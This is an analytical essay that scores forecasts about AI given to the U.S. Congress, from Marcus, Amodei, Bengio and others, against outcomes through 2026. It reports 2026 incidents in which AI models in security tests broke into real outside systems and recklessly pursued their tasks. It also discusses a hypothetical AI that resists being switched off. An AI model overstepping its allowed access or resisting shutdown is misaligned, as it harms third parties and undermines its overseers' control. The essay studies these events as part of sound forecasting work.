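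AI began doing a substantial share of the work of improving AI about three years after the hearing, but as of December 2026 it could not do that work alone. Whether "a lot more" has happened depends on which of these it means. Marcus's range was too wide to be wrong, but he was right to include the early date, which most senators would have found far-fetched at the time.

### Long-term risk

When Marcus said in May 2023 that AI was not yet at the stage of long-term risk, the systems he was describing could manage software tasks of only a few minutes. He told Blumenthal that people would need to worry "as we start to approach machines that have a larger footprint on the world," and a moment earlier he had raised the example of a model with internet access that could order equipment or chemicals. By the end of 2025, companies were selling agents that browsed the web, wrote software and ran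 it, so his condition was arguably met within two and a half years.

The harm took a little longer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. People had misused a tool in that case, unlike in the incidents of 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

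The people who set up the tests are partly to blame, and a break-in is far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, the models did skilled work against strangers that nobody wanted done. This fits poorly with the idea that unreliable AI is safe because it is weak.

The companies have become more worried too. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for limits on AI, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models. Two months later, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet because of what it called significant risks (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,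 2026) wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Surveys measure concern rather than danger, but few of these people can still think the danger is distant.

None of this contradicts Marcus's remark, which was about May 2023. It would count against him if he had said the risk would stay far off, but he told the senators to prepare for it. His remark correctly described the situation at the time, so it can't be scored as a forecast. A listener who took it to mean that Congress had decades to act would have been badly misled, but only by ignoring the rest of his answer.

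Ding's remark that new technologies "take a very long time to diffuse" through militaries is also hard to check, because he gave neither a date nor a threshold. In December 2025 the Pentagon made a version of Gemini available to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. That is quick for a military, though giving people access to a chatbot is much easier than changing how an army fights.

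The incidents matter more for LeCun, who expected capable assistants to resemble a senator's staff. A good aide who saw signs that an exercise had become real would stop and ask. LeCun could answer that he never trusted language models, and that the systems he wanted to build would have to satisfy built-in constraints. But companies reached this level of ability with language models, so the constraints in his proposed design did not protect anyone in 2026.

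## Applying the same test to witnesses who warned of catastrophe

Risk proponents told Congress much more about what AI might do than about when. Only one of their catastrophic forecasts had both a clear event and a deadline that has passed. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. The best evidence at the end of 2025 was against his forecast, but when the three years ended in July 2026 the evidence was mixed. Most of the other forecasts are about human-level AI and, like those of Marcus and LeCun, are still unresolved.

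### The statements

Ten weeks after Marcus and Altman testified, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Their spoken remarks quoted below come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of July 25, 2023, and their written remarks come from *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) and *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*.

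In September 2024 the same subcommittee heard William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The Decoder reported Saunders's forecast under the headline *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House committee on competition with China in June 2025.

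Words in quotation marks are exact. The entries for Toner and Clark are paraphrases.

| Witness | Date | Part of the record | Words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Hirono | "this may take a long time" (AGI) | No date, not scored |
| Altman | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "maybe not super far" (more capable systems) | No date, not scored |
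| Amodei | July 25, 2023 | Written | "able to fill in all the missing pieces" (of a biological attack, in 2 to 3 years) | Deadline passed in July 2026, disputed |
| Amodei | July 25, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" (biological risks) | Deadline passed in July 2026, disputed |
| Amodei | July 25, 2023 | Spoken, to Hawley | "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" (the same risks) | Open for a few more weeks |
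| Amodei | July 25, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "might not be a whole lot more than that" (until risks from truly autonomous models) | Open, no firm date |
| Bengio | July 25, 2023 | Written | "within the next two decades, and possibly within the next few years" (human-level AI) | Open until 2043 |
| Bengio | July 25, 2023 | Written | "in as little as a few years" (loss of control) | Open, no firm date |
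| Bengio | July 25, 2023 | Written | "will doubtless show significant improvements and make fewer mistakes" (the next versions of ChatGPT) | True |
| Russell | July 25, 2023 | Written | "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI" (further scaling) | Open, has held so far |
| Saunders | September 17, 2024 | Opening statement | "as little as three years" (AGI) | Open, earliest date only |
| Toner | September 17, 2024 | Opening statement | Some people inside AI companies expect AGI in one to three years, many in ten or twenty | Other people's forecasts, not scored |
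| Clark | June 25, 2025 | Spoken | Truly transformative technology by the end of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |

Russell's line is a skeptical claim from a witness who warned about AI risk. The only forecast in the table that has clearly come true is Bengio's about ChatGPT. It does not concern catastrophe, and it was about as safe as Marcus's prediction that chatbots would hallucinate medical advice. If Bengio's forecast is read as unhedged, it gets the same Brier score as Marcus's, 0.02 or better.

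### Forecasts that can hardly fail

Together, Altman's two remarks allow for almost any outcome. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's May record, he made the first while arguing for a licensing agency and the second while urging Blumenthal to discuss future risks as well as current ones. He hedged both remarks and named no year for any catastrophe, so he barely counts as a risk proponent.

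Altman was firmer when Hawley asked about a six-month pause. He opposed it but said, "I expect there will be times" when OpenAI finds something it does not understand and really needs to stop. He gave no date for that either. The closest event so far is OpenAI's decision in October 2026 to stop training its most advanced models on the live internet.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) called it plausible that somebody would build AGI in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. Saunders used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which was a better definition than most witnesses had. But "as little as" gives only the earliest date, so he will not have been wrong if AGI has not arrived by then. AGI arriving sooner would count against the forecast more than AGI arriving later. Marcus's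 "2 years" or "20 years" for self-improvement had the same weakness, and neither forecast was scored.

TechTarget reported that Saunders also doubted OpenAI would "be ready in time" for AGI, a prediction nobody can check until AGI exists.

Toner's figures were about what other people believed. She told the senators that the "biggest disconnect" between insiders and the public was over AGI, a remark quoted by TIME, and she was reporting how seriously the companies took it. Russell also reported other people's views in writing, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years and an unnamed researcher who thought AGI was possible "from now onwards," but he offered no date of his own. Counting these as Toner's and Russell's own forecasts would break the rule that kept Tristan Harris's words from being scored as Marcus's.

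Clark's forecast has the nearest deadline, but what it predicts is the vaguest. If "truly transformative" means that AI changes what researchers in some field can do, AI's work in mathematics in 2026 is enough to make the forecast true. If it means a visible change in the economy, the forecast will probably be false on December 31, since Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment as of October. Because the result depends on the definition, the forecast should stay unscored whatever happens in the last weeks of the year.

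### Bengio's range

Bengio defined human-level AI as AI comparable to or better than people at most cognitive tasks. He had once expected it to take a few decades to a century. By July 2023 he thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible, and he was especially worried that it might take less than five years, because governments would need longer than that to prepare.

Bengio's range is close to LeCun's. Eight weeks after Bengio testified, LeCun told the Intelligence Committee that human-level AI might be a decade or two away, which is the later part of Bengio's range. Bengio had listed LeCun among the colleagues who shared his estimate. If human-level AI arrives in 2036, both men will have been right, and only an arrival before about 2033 would favor Bengio. They disagreed far more about whether such a machine would be dangerous than about when it would arrive.

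Senators tended to keep the early end of a range and drop the rest. Blumenthal told the July panel that everyone seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away." Bengio corrected him within minutes, saying that the timing was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research. Scoring the forecast from Blumenthal's summary would miss that correction.

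Bengio's forecast about losing control is harder to judge. He described an AI that works out that it can't achieve its goal if somebody turns it off, and so resists. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were not clearly of this kind. Anthropic found that its models had been reckless in pursuing the tasks they were given, but did not find that they were trying to protect themselves. The incidents do fit a rule that Russell proposed at the hearing, a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers. That was a recommendation, so it doesn't count as a correct forecast, though the behavior it addressed did occur three years later.

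The only number Bengio gave for a probability was a ratio. He told Blumenthal that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100." That could mean a cut from 50 percent to half a percent, or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, so the ratio doesn't show how likely he thought the disaster was.

### Amodei's forecast about biological attacks

Anthropic had spent six months studying whether language models could help somebody misuse biology. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of 2023 could supply part of it, "but incompletely and unreliably." He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that they would supply the rest.

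Amodei's extrapolation began with computing power. He wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give 6 to 20 times as much effective computation each year, or roughly 75 to 1,800 times as much after two and a half years.

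A forecaster still has to show how more computation would lead to useful help in a laboratory, and Amodei did not do so in public. He only outlined the study, for obvious reasons, and offered senators a private briefing. Outsiders could not tell how many of the missing pieces the models already had, or whether more computation would supply the rest.

He worded the forecast differently each time. In writing, he called the risk "substantial" and said it would arise only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place." In his opening statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he again called the risk "substantial" but left out the condition. Later he told Blumenthal that the risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years." At the end he advised Hawley to aim for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

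The written version scores four out of five for precision. It has an event, a threshold ("all the missing pieces"), a date and a condition, but no numerical probability. The spoken versions lose the point for the condition. "Likely" is the only wording that converts easily into a probability.

Two years from the hearing was July 25, 2025, and three years was July 25, 2026, so the forecast period had not ended by the end of 2025.

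The leading companies did add safeguards, so a strict scorer could throw out the written forecast because its condition never held. But the companies also test what their models can do with the safeguards removed, and anybody with some skill can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. A scorer can therefore still check whether the ability arrived on time.

The warning is less clear about what had to happen. On one reading, models had to become able to give real help. They already gave some help in 2023, so this has to mean more than a useful hint. A fair test is whether people without specialist training do clearly better at the laboratory work with a model than with the internet alone. On the other reading, attacks had to become easier in practice, so that more people could carry one out. The phrase "enabling many more actors" in Amodei's opening statement fits this second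 reading better.

### The companies' own decisions

The main evidence that models could give real help is that the companies began taking precautions against it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological and similar weapons. In July, eight days before Amodei's two years ended, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent.

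Neither company said its model had definitely become that dangerous. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the danger, as it had for every earlier model, and OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence. A company that takes precautions at a 20 percent chance of danger would have acted the same way.

Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models describes one of the results behind the company's decision. People wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. That is a large difference, but the exercise didn't test whether anyone could carry out the plans. The same limit applies to a 2023 exercise Russell had cited, in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to MIT students and advise them on how to obtain one.

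In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two danger thresholds for such weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. This fits Amodei's forecast quite well, because he never said the weapons would be new. But the card came out about two months after his deadline, and it too records how Anthropic chose to treat a model, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration.

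Amodei also runs Anthropic, so he is partly judging his own forecast when the company makes these decisions. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. However, strict safeguards are expensive and sometimes block legitimate biologists, and OpenAI made much the same decision even though it had no reason to make Amodei look good.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Their tasks stood in for the main stages of producing a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025, around Amodei's two-year mark.

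AI made no significant difference. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without it.

Those percentages amount to about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth to AI nearly tripling it. The AI group did slightly better on the other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including 69 percent against 55 percent at growing cells, and its members tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

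The trial is still much stronger evidence about the mid-2025 models than a written plan, because it tested the step that Amodei left out of his public argument. If those models could have supplied all the missing pieces, far more than one novice in twenty should have finished.

The trial can't settle the whole forecast, for two reasons. First, its participants were novices, while "many more actors" might also include people with some training in biology, who could need less help and make better use of it. Saunders told the senators in September 2024 that OpenAI's newest system could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, according to The Decoder. Second, the trial ended nearly a year before the forecast period did. Over that year, the length of software tasks that the best agents could finish grew severalfold, though that does not show how much better they became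 at guiding hands-on work.

### Had attacks become easier?

No large AI-assisted biological attack had come to light by December 2026. That is weak evidence about whether attacks had become easier, because large biological attacks were extremely rare to begin with.

Suppose that, without AI, one would happen every fifty years on average. The chance of getting through three years without one is

e^(−3/50) ≈ 94 percent

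If AI tripled the danger, the chance would still be

e^(−9/50) ≈ 84 percent

Three years without an attack are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk stayed the same as if it tripled. The rate of one attack every fifty years is a guess, but any rate that low gives a similar result.

A warning like this one can also prevent what it predicts. If Amodei persuaded companies to add safeguards and the safeguards worked, attacks would have stayed difficult because people listened to him. Anyone who predicts a disaster that does not happen can make this argument, so it should not count in a forecaster's favor. The possibility is still a good reason to give more weight to tests of what models can do.

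### The verdict on Amodei

| Reading | End of 2025 | At the deadline, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models can give real help | Probably not, for novices in a laboratory | Undecided |
| Attacks are easier in fact | No sign of it | No sign of it |

If "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, the forecast has a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.20 if it came true and between 0.30 and 0.64 if it did not. The first row could still prove true or false, and the second looks more likely false, so the forecast stays unscored under the rule for statements whose readings disagree. Repeating the laboratory trial with the best models of July 2026 would probably settle the first row. Amodei was probably right about the direction, but his predicted date was somewhat early.

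Amodei did better on a danger that he treated as secondary. He suspected that similar misuse might be possible in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology. In November 2025, within his three-year window, Anthropic reported the spying campaign in which hackers had used Claude for most of the work. His remark was too tentative to score, but senators who prepared only for biological misuse would have been unprepared for the cyber misuse that came first.

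Amodei also thought that in two to three years AI might produce extraordinary insights across many sciences. The famous results came a few months after that deadline and were mostly in mathematics. This forecast also has no score because he said "may."

### Where skeptics and risk proponents agreed

Marcus told the subcommittee in May 2023 that "we cannot remotely guarantee" that current systems are safe. Bengio wrote in July that no advanced system was then "demonstrably safe" against loss of control. Bengio had a narrower danger in mind, but both were saying that nobody could prove the systems safe.

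Russell gave Blumenthal an example of such a proof from nuclear power. By his recollection, reactor designers once had to show that a reactor would have a major accident no more than once in 10,000 years, then once in a million, and now once in 10 million. With 400 reactors running, the first standard would allow an accident about every 25 years and the last about every 25,000. Engineers can calculate this risk because they understand the materials and the design. Russell thought the understanding of AI was in its infancy.

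Marcus and Bengio's statement was true in 2023 and still true in December 2026, after companies had watched their own models break into other people's computers. Neither man gets much credit for it, because it is another claim that a single failure can confirm. It also doesn't show whether the skeptics or the witnesses who warned of catastrophe forecast better.

The two sides agreed more about the weaknesses of language models than their reputations suggest. Russell also cited the law professor whom a chatbot had falsely accused. He wrote that language models were bad at devising complex plans and still could not reliably add long numbers. He thought AGI would require several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world and a way to manage activity over long periods. LeCun could have agreed with most of this. Bengio wrote that he and LeCun both thought AI was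 still missing something to do with reasoning.

Russell said the models planned poorly because a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before answering, so it can't work on a hard problem for as long as the problem requires. This described the models he had seen well. Reasoning models got around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because a model runs the whole text through its layers again for each new word. Bengio had guessed that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough" on the missing pieces, and OpenAI released o1 fourteen months later.

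Russell and LeCun disagreed about how much comfort to take from the weaknesses. Russell reminded the senators that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's story shows that a missing idea can turn up overnight, while the decades of false starts in AI that LeCun described show that it usually doesn't. Russell thought it far better to prepare too early than too late, so his argument did not depend on which would happen this time.

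Auto-GPT, an early agent program, alarmed Marcus, the skeptic, more than it did Amodei. When Blumenthal asked about it in July, Amodei replied that such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet" and that he did not see much danger from them so far. He was worried about where they were heading.

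## Comparing precision and calibration

The testimony does not show that either side forecast better than the other. The risk proponents stated their forecasts a little more precisely, but the two groups' Brier scores overlap so much that dropping one sentence of testimony can reverse their order. In studies where people on both sides gave actual probabilities, how much they worried about AI was unrelated to their accuracy on short-term questions. Nearly all of those forecasters underestimated AI progress, though, and the least worried group predicted the smallest gains.

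### The combined scores

The scores below are this reference's own. The witnesses gave no probabilities, no forecasting organization has checked the numbers, and the scorer already knew what AI could do by late 2026.

Each claim can have two Brier scores. The generous score uses the reading most favorable to the witness within the ranges set out earlier, and the strict score uses the least favorable. For forecasts of human-level AI, both scores are for whether it would arrive by the end of 2025. A dash means the claim can't be scored fairly on that reading.

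| Group | Claim | Precision | End of 2025 | December 2026 | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Marcus: chatbots will hallucinate medical advice | 1 | True | True | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Skeptical | Marcus: current systems are inherently unreliable | 1 | True | True for ordinary work, borderline for tidy programming tasks | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Skeptical | Marcus: current technology can't fully avoid harmful advice to teenagers | 3 | True, but one failure is enough | Same | – | – |
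| Skeptical | Marcus: AGI in maybe 50 years | 2 | Open | Open, looks too late | under 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Skeptical | LeCun: human-level AI in a decade or two | 2 | Open | Open | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| Skeptical | LeCun: language models can't plan | 1 | Fair for 2023, false as a forecast | Same | – | 0.98 |
| Skeptical | LeCun: language models can't reason | 1 | Too strong for 2023, false as a forecast | Same, more clearly | – | 0.98 |
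| Skeptical | LeCun: AI that plans in the real world, probably within a decade | 2 | Open | Open | – | – |
| Risk | Bengio: the next versions of ChatGPT will make fewer mistakes | 2 | True | True | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Risk | Bengio: human-level AI within two decades | 3 | Open | Open | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Risk | Bengio: loss of control in as little as a few years | 1 | Open | Open | – | – |
| Risk | Amodei: biological risks likely in 2 to 3 years | 3 | Open, evidence against | Disputed | 0.04 | 0.64 |
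| Risk | Saunders: AGI in as little as three years | 2 | Open | Open | – | – |
| Risk | Clark: truly transformative technology by the end of 2026 | 1 | Open | Open for a few more weeks | – | – |

The skeptical verdict on hallucination has held up, and the problem affects even professional writers on AI. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

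The eight skeptical claims average 1.6 points for precision, and the six from risk proponents average 2.0. Part of the gap probably exists because Bengio wrote all three of his forecasts in advance, while LeCun gave all four of his in answer to senators. Using the written version of Amodei's forecast would raise the risk proponents' average to 2.2.

Here is the arithmetic for two claims from each side:

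- **Marcus on medical advice.** The event happened, so the usual range for an unhedged statement gives a score between (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001 and (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225.
- **LeCun on planning.** If the sentence is a forecast that language models would stay unable to plan, it failed. At 99 percent the score is (0.99 − 0)² = 0.98. If it only describes the models of September 2023, there is nothing to score.
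- **Bengio on human-level AI.** Suppose his range means a median of ten years. The end of 2025 came 2.44 years after he testified. If the yearly chance starts near zero and rises, he gave human-level AI about a 4 percent chance by then, and scores 0.04² = 0.0016. If the chance starts high and falls, he gave it 29 percent and scores 0.084.
- **Amodei on biological attacks.** At 80 percent, the top of the range for "likely," he scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the forecast came true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. His two scores are far apart because the outcome is in dispute as well as the wording.

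The skeptics look better than the risk proponents on the generous readings, where their claims average about 0.0001 and the proponents' about 0.01. They look worse on the strict readings, where the averages are 0.35 and 0.25. LeCun's remarks on planning and reasoning account for nearly all of the rise in the skeptics' average. Without them, the skeptics' strict average is 0.03.

The choice of quotations affects the result as much as the choice of readings. Someone compiling Bengio's warnings would probably have left out his remark about ChatGPT, which was a safe one. Without it, his group's strict average rises from 0.25 to 0.36, slightly worse than the skeptics'. A compiler could make either side score better by deleting one quotation, even if all the remaining quotations were accurate.

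Hindsight is harder to remove. It helps that the ranges for words such as "likely" come from research unrelated to AI. But reading LeCun's remark on planning as a description rather than a forecast was a judgment call, and a scorer in 2023 would not have known that this reading would spare him a score of 0.98. Readers who distrust the decision can use the strict column.

### How little the wait for AGI has shown

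The two sides differ most visibly in their dates for AGI, yet the end of 2025 was too early to separate them. Take Marcus's fifty years and the range of 5 to 20 years that Russell quoted from Geoffrey Hinton. On the constant-chance reading, Marcus's figure gives AGI a 3.6 percent chance by the end of 2025. Suppose that Hinton's range has an 80 percent chance of being right, with 10 percent left over on each side. If the early 10 percent is spread evenly over the first five years, the chance by the end of 2025, counting from Russell's testimony, is

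10% × 2.44 ÷ 5 ≈ 4.9%

The forecast that sounds alarming and the one that sounds relaxed therefore differ by only about one percentage point. The absence of AGI was 96.4 percent likely under Marcus's forecast and 95.1 percent likely under the other, a likelihood ratio of 1.01 to 1 in Marcus's favor.

The same assumptions show how long a scorer would have to wait for a useful answer. The table spreads the 80 percent evenly over the fifteen years in the range.

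| No AGI by the end of | Chance of AGI by then, fifty-year median | Chance by then, 5 to 20 years | Odds in favor of the fifty-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 2030 | 10% | 23% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2035 | 16% | 50% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 2040 | 22% | 76% | 3.3 to 1 |

AGI's arrival would tell us much more about which forecast was better than another year without it would. The shorter forecast gives 2030 about a 5.3 percent chance and the longer one about 1.3 percent, so AGI arriving that year would favor the shorter forecast by roughly 4 to 1. Skeptics can therefore build up a good record over many years and lose much of it in the year AGI arrives.

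### Nine right out of twelve

Suppose that a witness had made twelve forecasts that could be marked right or wrong, and nine were right. That sounds like a good record. But if the twelve were a sample of how well this person forecasts in general, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate would be

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, 0.75, n is 12 and z is 1.96. This gives a range of 47 to 91 percent. The witness could be an excellent forecaster or slightly worse than a coin. Somebody who tossed a coin for every answer would get nine or more right about 7 percent of the time.

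Telling which of two forecasters is more accurate is harder still. If one is right 75 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, a scorer would need about 150 claims from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The congressional table has fourteen claims, and by the end of 2025 only four had a clear verdict that did not depend on how one read the sentence. All four were true, and Marcus made three of them.

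Those three claims also overlap. Chatbots that hallucinate medical advice are unreliable, and some of the harmful advice they give to teenagers will be hallucinated. When claims tend to be true or false together, three of them may count for little more than one.

Calibration needs even more data, because the scorer has to group forecasts by probability and check each group. Suppose a witness is 90 percent sure of each of four forecasts, and all four come true. That result has a 66 percent chance if the witness is well calibrated and a 32 percent chance if such forecasts come true only three-quarters of the time, so it can't rule out serious overconfidence. Calibration can't be measured at all for these witnesses.

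Marcus has come closer to stating a probability outside Congress. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that he would "bet a lot" on diminishing returns from language models but would not bet the whole species on it. He said even a 5 percent chance of being wrong would be enough reason to prepare. That is a sensible way to treat an uncertain forecast, but the 5 percent was hypothetical, so it can't be scored as his estimate.

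### 2,218 claims, graded by language models

Marcus has written far more than he has testified, so his newsletter provides more claims to score. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt (2026) used language models to extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts going back to May 2022 and compare each with the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was "more right than wrong" where the evidence could be checked, and did best when he was specific and technical.

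Goldblatt gave more detail in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage copied. The models rated 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucination as supported and 41 percent of 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI as contradicted. Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall held up worst against the evidence, and Marcus made more of them over time even as the contradictions accumulated.

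The 2,218 claims are a much larger sample than the fourteen sentences of testimony, and the sampling error on a percentage is only about 2 points. But a large sample doesn't reduce grading mistakes, and no human had checked the verdicts. Claude produced the headline figures from its own judgment, without recording its reasons or sources for each claim. ChatGPT did a more cautious cross-check, comparing 164 themes with the AI companies' own documentation, which is unlikely to confirm that their products are bad.

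A little leniency would be enough to change the result. Suppose that the grader never rejects a sound claim but accepts one in five of the others. Then a reported 57 percent means a true rate of

(0.57 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 46%

and "more right than wrong" becomes more wrong than right. The one in five is invented for the example. Nobody knows the real figure, because nobody has regraded a random sample by hand. Goldblatt accepted the criticism, agreed that there was no evidence trail, and called the likeness to "a structured first draft" fair. Asking language models to judge claims about language models is also circular, as Goldblatt acknowledged.

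Critics on the forum found a more basic problem with the list itself. Its supported claims include descriptions and opinions, such as that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand, that a Google chatbot is not sentient, and that the public has not realized what AI can't yet do. The sorting rules used for the testimony would have removed most of these before the count.

Repetition also distorts the count. A newsletter writer who makes the same sound point about hallucination fifty times is credited with fifty correct claims, so the total mostly measures which subjects the writer returned to. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less if Marcus had used it to support a false one. That would be closer to how people read him, since his critics dispute what he concludes from hallucination, and few deny that it happens.

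### Turning a prediction upside down

Marcus also graded a set of his own predictions about 2024. He gave himself seven out of seven and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted the year better. He gave one point if Marcus's version clearly fitted better, none if the opposite clearly did, and partial credit otherwise.

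| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance, with GPT-5 absent or disappointing | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies kept cutting prices |
| Very little protection from competitors | 0.8 | Unclear, leaning toward true |
| No robust solution to hallucination | 1 | There was none |
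| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest ever |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Profits were large and concentrated |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that 4 would also be defensible, and perhaps 5, but not 7.

Negating a prediction is a good way to expose an empty one, because its opposite sounds absurd. The opposite of "They're going to hallucinate medical advice" is that chatbots would never do so, and no one had told the senators that. Bengio's remark about ChatGPT also fails this test, since hardly anybody expected the next versions to be worse. Many people believed the opposite of LeCun's claim that language models can't plan, so there was a real risk that his claim would prove wrong.

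But inversion puts narrow predictions at a disadvantage. The opposite of "seven to ten models" is "fewer than seven or more than ten," which covers far more possibilities. If every number from 1 to 30 had seemed equally likely beforehand, Marcus's range would have had a 13 percent chance of being right and its opposite 87 percent. Precise forecasts will usually lose to their opposites, while safe ones will usually win. Because the test checks only whether a forecast was true, it should be combined with some measure of difficulty.

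Marcus called the critique uncharitable and objected most strongly to the score of zero for "no massive advance." He had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when others thought it was imminent, and OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. His objection has some merit, because in January 2024 a prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76 percent chance of appearing before 2025, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.58. Marcus's prediction scores 0.02 or better if it is read as unhedged and only about GPT-5. But it failed as a claim about AI progress, because OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 in 2024. Both readings are plausible and give opposite verdicts, so the prediction would go unscored under the rule used for the testimony.

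He also said that many companies had only tried AI, which he did not count as adoption. This dispute would be easier to settle by late 2026, but only if both men first agreed on how many companies would have to use AI, and for how long, to count as lasting adoption.

Critics of Marcus often accuse him of moving his thresholds. In the comments on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, one reader joked that he would object that AI had solved only five of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems and would need a new approach for the last. Forecasters who expect rapid progress can move their thresholds too. Anyone who forecast AGI by 2027 will be tempted to count an agent that does most office work as AGI, even if their original definition required more. Marcus's bet with Brundage avoids this problem for both men because they listed the ten tasks beforehand and left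 the verdict to a panel.

The graders in this dispute were not neutral either. Marcus graded his own predictions, and Habryka runs a forum where many people expect AI to advance quickly and become dangerous. Their scores differed by 3.75 points, though they were grading the same seven predictions against the same year. At least one reader of the exchange sided with Marcus on most of the issues without having expected to.

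### Confidence, and predictions that cannot fail

Ed Zitron, a technology writer who thinks the AI industry is close to collapse, has a larger following than most academic skeptics and a much worse record. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the linked posts, and discarded any predictions that couldn't be checked. Luu found that nearly all the predictions that had resolved were wrong, including repeated forecasts that models would stop improving.

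Zitron was also extremely confident. When Google forecast 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, he wrote that the number was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company," and its revenue grew 22 percent the next year. Luu would put the confidence of some of these statements at 99.9999 percent or higher. A wrong forecast made with that much confidence gets a Brier score of almost 1, the worst possible score.

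An average score can hide bad forecasts if it includes predictions that were nearly certain to come true. Zitron once predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user listed this as a failure because OpenAI did not collapse. Luu went back to the post and found that OpenAI had raised the money, but left the prediction out because it was nearly certain to come true. If a commentator is certain and wrong about ten things, adding 990 predictions of this kind brings the average Brier score to about 0.01, which is better than that of almost any serious forecaster.

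Zitron's later forecasts include fewer dates. After one of them, he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time," and Luu suspects that this was a reaction to being wrong so often. Forecasters can avoid being marked wrong by making vaguer forecasts, so it helps to report precision alongside accuracy.

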